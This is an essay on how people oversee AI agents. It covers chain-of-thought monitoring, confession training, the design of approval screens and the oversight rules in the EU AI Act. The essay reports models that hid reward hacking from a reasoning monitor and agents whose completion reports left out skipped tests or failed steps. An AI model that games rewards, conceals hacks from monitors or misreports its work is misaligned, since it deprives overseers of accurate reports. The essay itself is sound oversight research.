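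If developers use such a monitor in training to penalise the model whenever its reasoning mentions a hack, the model can avoid the penalty by hacking without mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which this seems to have happened by accident, when a penalty for taking shortcuts was also applied to the model's written reasoning.

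The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also says that terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common.

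Someone who watched only the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start, 11 of them unmentioned in the reasoning, there would be 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Unmentioned shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned ones would have fallen by about a tenth.

Google also looked at a similar run in which the grader could not see the reasoning. In that run, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and was not part of training any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

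Training on approval could also make completion reports less accurate. If reviewers reject every report that mentions a skipped test, an agent can earn more approval either by running the test or by not mentioning that it skipped it. Not mentioning it is usually easier, and reviewers who do not read the log will reward both equally.

Other companies have also exposed reasoning to graders by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function while training Claude Mythos, and that the same error affected two other models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes similar exposure at OpenAI. The reviewer mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which offered evidence that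 the exposure had not made the models' reasoning less useful for monitoring. The two cases are compatible because a grader that can see the reasoning does not necessarily penalise what it contains.

### Rewarding a separate honest report

Another approach is to reward the account separately from the work. Joglekar, Chen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI tested this in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*. After a model gives its main answer, it writes a second text, the confession, about whether it followed its instructions and where it fell short. A judge rewards the confession only for honesty, and admitting a fault does not affect the reward for the main answer.

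In the invented example, the agent lost approval by honestly reporting its failure. If its confession were rewarded separately, an agent that had failed could still earn the full reward for the confession by admitting the failure. The method relies on the truth being the easiest way to earn that reward, which is plausible when the fault is blatant, because a convincing cover-up takes more work than an admission.

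The researchers trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke false statements, broken instructions and reward hacking. When the model misbehaved or left something out of its main answer, it often admitted this in the confession, and training made the confessions modestly more honest. On average, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. That figure depends on how often the model misbehaved, so it does not mean the model confessed to 95.6% of its faults.

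Confessions do not make the main answer more honest. If developers still reward that answer for winning approval, the agent has the same incentive as before to say "all tests pass". The operator benefits only if they see the confession or another system acts on it. A model also cannot confess to a mistake it has not recognised. The programmers' silent defects passed every required check, so an agent could honestly report no mistakes and still hand over faulty code.

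The separation could also fail once operators start using the confessions. They may reject the work whenever an agent admits a fault, as they often should. If a developer later trains the agent on those decisions, admitting a fault will again lower its reward. To keep confessions honest, developers would have to exclude decisions influenced by confessions from the agent's reward, even though operators' decisions are an obvious source of training data.

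## What an approval screen should show

Few operators have any say in how a company trains its agents, but whoever designs the approval screen decides how much of the operator's evidence comes from the agent. If the screen opens on the completion report and keeps the log behind a link, the agent supplies most of the evidence for reviewing its own work. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich note that research on trust in automation has always assumed that somebody designed the display. But a coding agent writes the report that a developer reads to judge its code, whereas a pilot checks an autopilot against an altimeter reading that the autopilot didn't produce.

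Removing the agent's account may lead operators to refuse good work. A log shows that an agent deleted a file, but not that it took the file for a duplicate or found the instructions ambiguous. An operator who has to work out the purpose of 59 tool calls from the calls alone will be slower, and may not see why the work was needed.

### Four screens for the same kind of request

Hossain and colleagues ran the most direct test of what an approval screen should show. Each of their 80 volunteers judged 12 requests on one of four screens. The requests came from simulated work with email, shared documents and purchasing, and half would have broken a restriction the user had set.

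The conventional prompt showed a short description of the next action, and the detailed prompt added its exact settings, such as the file and recipient. The log screen added the user's original restriction and a chronological record of the agent's actions. The consequence screen, which the researchers call the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log screen but connected them. In the example of the auditor's file, it showed the user's restriction at the top and the pending transfer beside the file's history. A line just above the buttons read "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows". The screen did not label this a violation, so the reviewer still had to compare the line with the restriction.

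| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | d′ (calculated) | c (calculated) | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 1.26 | −0.75 | 16.3 s |
| Detailed prompt | 43.3% | 90.0% | 1.45 | −0.56 | 23.4 s |
| Log screen | 32.5% | 87.5% | 1.60 | −0.35 | 38.6 s |
| Consequence screen | 24.2% | 85.8% | 1.77 | −0.19 | 33.2 s |

For the consequence screen, the calculation is

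d′ = z(0.858) − z(0.242) = 1.07 + 0.70 = 1.77

Reviewers became stricter with each richer screen, since c moved towards zero, but strictness alone does not explain these rates. If people with the conventional prompt had raised their threshold until they approved 85.8% of legitimate requests, they would still have approved about 43% of unsafe ones, compared with 24% for people with the consequence screen. People with the consequence screen also scored 82% on comprehension questions about the requests, against 57% with the conventional prompt. Their confidence matched their accuracy more closely too, whereas the redesigned display for Magentic-UI seemed to make people surer of their mistakes.

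With only 20 people per screen, the gain in discrimination is uncertain. If the decisions were independent, the 95% interval for the rise from the conventional prompt to the consequence screen would be about zero to 1.1 for d′ and 0.3 to 0.8 for c. The evidence that the consequence screen made people more cautious is therefore stronger than the evidence that it made them more discerning, although the best estimate is that it did both.

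Most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from giving people more facts rather than arranging them better. After adjustment for differences between people and scenarios, the consequence screen had 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals than the log screen, but the interval includes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not preregister their analyses and describe them as exploratory. On violations that depended on a chain of several steps, each screen had 7 unsafe approvals out of 30. One sentence may be too short to explain how a restricted record passed through three files before reaching an attachment.

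The consequence screen took about twice as long as the conventional prompt, and people rated the work as more demanding (43 against 27 on a 100-point scale). Someone who reviews a hundred requests a day would spend an extra 28 minutes on them. People also approved fewer legitimate requests with the consequence screen. If one request in ten is faulty and people approve at the rates in the study, the consequence screen is better when the harm from a bad approval is more than about 1.7 times the benefit of a good one. If one request in a hundred is faulty, the harm has to be about 19 times the benefit. Counting the extra review time would raise both ratios. The approval rates might also change when faults are rarer, because people in the study saw a violation in every second request and had good reason to stay alert.

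The evidence on the consequence screen comes from a recorder that captures the agent's tool calls and their effects, but not the agent's own account of its work. Other software then traces which files the agent built from which sources. An agent therefore can't improve its chances of approval by describing its work more persuasively. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that Anthropic withholds the agent's prose from its automated approver for the same reason.

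Reviewers still have to trust whatever produces the statement of consequences. Those statements were correct in the experiment, but when Hossain and colleagues tested the monitoring software separately, it caught 107 of 120 violations. It caught 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps, and only 51 of 80 when part of the record was missing. A confident statement that leaves out the raw invoice rows could mislead a reviewer just as an agent's report could. The researchers suggest testing whether people catch deliberately wrong statements.

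The experiment did not vary what the agent wrote about itself on any of its four screens. It is good reason to give reviewers recorded facts, but it does not show how much those facts help when a reassuring report appears next to them.

### Connecting claims to evidence

An approval screen could keep the agent's account without relying on it by linking each claim to the action behind it. *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that reports a 4.2-point gain in accuracy when the experiment's log shows a smaller gain or none. With the proposed design, a reviewer could filter for claims that the evidence contradicts or fails to support, then trace this one to the log without reading everything the agent wrote. The design should help if people skip checks because checking takes too much work, but the paper reports no test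 with reviewers.

Software has to make these links while the agent works, because they are hard to reconstruct afterwards. *What Happens During Autonomous Deep Research After the User Steps Away?* (2026) describes an attempt to trace how AI research agents used what they had found. Only 6 of 11,241 pieces of text in the agents' first drafts contained a web address, and none had a citation marker. The researchers also looked for wording copied from the search results, but most matches were short proper names that appeared in several results, so they abandoned the method as inadequate.

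If the agent supplies the links, they are part of its account and can be wrong too. *TRACER* (2026), a study of agents that work with both text and images, lists failures such as referring to tool calls that don't exist and citing a search result when the agent had relied on an earlier description of a picture. One way to test whether the agent relied on the evidence it cites is to remove that evidence and see whether the agent still makes the same claim.

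Even an accurate link does little if nobody opens it. Participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment opened a source only about a quarter of the time, and some of Magentic-UI's reviewers were reassured by evidence they had not examined. Printing the relevant line beside the claim is probably better, so that an operator who reads "All tests pass" also sees "42 passed, 3 failed" without having to click.

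Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose linking each claim about an action to the tool call that performed it, and each claim about an outcome to the action that verified it. The screen would mark any outcome claim that no action had verified. About a third of the claims they extracted were about outcomes, so a typical report of four claims would have one or two to check.

The difficulty is deciding which claims to mark. If an approval screen relied on a judge as lenient as the language model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used, it would leave most unsupported claims unmarked, and operators might assume that somebody had checked them. Ordinary software can check the simplest claims more reliably by recording whether a test program ran, whether it reported failures and whether the agent pushed its changes. Labelling other claims "not checked" would be more accurate than giving them a green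 tick.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (2026) similarly proposes that review screens separate facts the surrounding system has verified from summaries the model wrote, and note whether the evidence is current, out of date or missing. It also warns against implying that a request is right because all its details match. For example, an agent can send the file it said it would, to the right address, when the user wanted a different file.

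### Looking at the work before the account

A screen could also show the log before the agent's account. Reviewers would then form their own impression of the work first, and a false claim might surprise them, as the wrong scores surprised people who had a CV in front of them. However, a raw log is slow to read. For code, a list of changed files and the test output would be a more practical starting point than a record of every search the agent made.

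The evidence for this order is indirect and comes from experiments that made people think before they accepted an AI system's advice. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked 199 people to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw the suggestion, depending on which of three designs, known as cognitive forcing functions, they used.

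When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing design. The forcing design also raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. But people working without the AI got 49% of the same questions right, so the forcing design recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to bad advice.

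Overall accuracy was almost the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, this implies that forcing lowered accuracy by roughly 5 percentage points when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that judging first works better than a short delay. People liked and trusted the AI less in the conditions where they were better at resisting its mistakes, which is another reason not to choose an approval screen by satisfaction scores.

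Judging first is also harder with an agent than with a plate of food. An operator can't repeat six hours of programming to form an independent opinion, and Berger and colleagues found that people who commit to an answer often reject correct advice that contradicts it. Asking smaller questions is more realistic. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's answers to difficult questions helped people when the model was right but gave no meaningful gain when it was wrong. People who answered parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. An approval screen could likewise ask "What should happen when a customer gets a full refund?" before it displays the agent's claim that refunds work, so that the reviewer knows which test to look for.

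### Showing what the agent did not do

Links and marks help only with claims the agent makes. They would not have helped with the playlist report in *AgentDecept*, which mentioned the added songs but left out the failed removals. Asking the agent to list what it did not do might help, but the operator would still be relying on the agent's own account.

Software can find some omissions by comparing the plan with the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest showing which planned steps have no matching action and which actions were not in the plan. Such a screen could raise many false alarms. In their data, on average, agents abandoned 27.7% of the steps in their plans, and 87% of the types of action in a log appeared in no plan. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed its code. A missing step is therefore worth showing when it was a check,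 such as running the tests, but highlighting every departure will mostly draw attention to ordinary adjustments.

The record can have gaps too. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) describes a research assistant that runs on the user's own computer and labels each file it produces as current, stale or unverified. The tool notes in its record when a step involves more files than it can compare, or when a file is too large to check in full. It also marks which links between files it observed and which it inferred. A reviewer can then tell whether a step changed nothing else or was not fully checked.

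When an approval screen shows that evidence is missing, somebody has to decide what to do about it. Hossain and colleagues had their software block every request it could not assess. When part of the record was missing, agents completed only 76.7% of legitimate tasks. The researchers suggest sending uncertain requests to a person instead, with a statement of what evidence is missing. People could then focus on the requests the software cannot assess, as long as these are rare enough for people to read.

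### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The current text of Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires companies to design high-risk AI systems, including their interface tools, so that people can oversee them effectively. Companies must also enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, defined in the law as a tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on a system's output. Overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

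These requirements do not apply yet. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for systems with listed uses, such as in education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by certain product-safety laws. Most systems already on the market by then fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. An agent that assesses asylum applications might count as high-risk, while a coding agent that repairs a date parser normally would not.

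Awareness of the risks is a weak remedy by itself. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on the companies that provide AI systems does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias. The bias also depends on the organisation that uses the system and on the people it assigns to oversight. Even a good screen can fail if an employer expects 200 approvals an hour. The survey by Wu and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely than others to approve without close review.

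Laux and Ruschemeier also expect the awareness rule to be hard to enforce, because proving that someone relied too much on a system usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on automation bias. Standards could also call for tests with planted faults, where the right decision is known in advance. A company could then report how many faulty actions people approve when using its screen, which is more informative than evidence that they have read a warning.

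### Different decisions need different screens

Article 14 also says that oversight should be proportionate to a system's risks, autonomy and context. The same principle makes sense within a single session, because an agent's account of its work can be useful for one decision but dangerous for another.

Routine steps, such as reading a file or running a code formatter, are often best left without an approval screen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends letting low-risk, reversible actions run and recording them for later inspection. Medium-risk actions would trigger a notification and allow perhaps 30 seconds to cancel, and only high-risk, irreversible or expensive ones would wait for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) likewise sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do, partly because too many prompts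 lead people to approve by reflex. Claude Code's users already approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, so a longer explanation on each one would mostly give them more to read.

The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also suggests that a system could learn to automatically approve actions that the user always approves. This seems unwise except for harmless actions, because the approval record looks the same whether the operator was satisfied with an action or just too tired to check it.

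Progress messages are still useful during routine work. An operator who has been away can use them to see where the agent has got to, and they can expose a misunderstanding before it causes serious problems. If an agent announces that it is looking for hotels in Birmingham, Alabama, a user who meant Birmingham in England can stop it at once. The user doesn't need a log to catch this mistake, because they are comparing the message with their own intention. As long as the agent's later requests still appear with recorded facts, operators won't be approving them on the basis of the message alone.

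The screen should show a plan prominently because the plan is what the operator is reviewing. There is no log to check yet, and the operator is the best judge of whether the agent has understood the task. The main danger is that a tidy plan hides a doubtful assumption. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested ways to make 214 people examine an AI system's plans for writing tasks. Questions about a plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental load. Participants thought it was more helpful to consider what would happen if a step changed, but this worked less well. Combining the two methods may have been no better or even worse.

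An operator planning the aquarium visit might therefore benefit from a question about where the agent thinks the family lives. Ghosh and colleagues studied writing rather than agents that act on websites or files, so their result may not fully apply to such agents. Once the work starts, the screen should show the log instead of the plan, because a good plan is no evidence that the agent followed it.

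Before an irreversible action, such as deleting a database or sending a confidential file, the screen should first show the recorded facts: the exact command, what it will affect, who will receive anything it sends, and any restriction that applies. The agent's reason can appear below these facts, labelled as its own. Approval should cover only the action on the screen, so that the software requests approval again if the agent later changes the recipient. An extra 17 seconds is reasonable for a decision nobody can undo, but not for every file an agent opens.

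Removing all explanatory text from the approval screen would shut out some operators. A person who can't read shell commands needs a plain description, and someone who uses a screen reader may learn little from a row of screenshots. Yan's participants, who had no software background, made fairly good decisions with plain descriptions of each action. Where possible, the surrounding software should generate these descriptions from the recorded command, so that operators who need them don't have to rely on the agent's honesty.

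Operators most need an agent's report when the work is finished, which is also when they can trust it least. They can't read a whole night of tool calls the next morning, and a good report shows which files matter and why the agent changed its approach. But they may have seen none of the work, so they have few expectations that a false claim would contradict. A sensible screen would show the changed files and test results first, then the agent's report, with evidence beside its main claims and a mark on any unverified outcome. For important changes, before opening the report, the operator could write down one or two things that must work. They may still have to read the code, because a screen can show, for example, that tests of a refund feature passed but not that they tested the right refunds.
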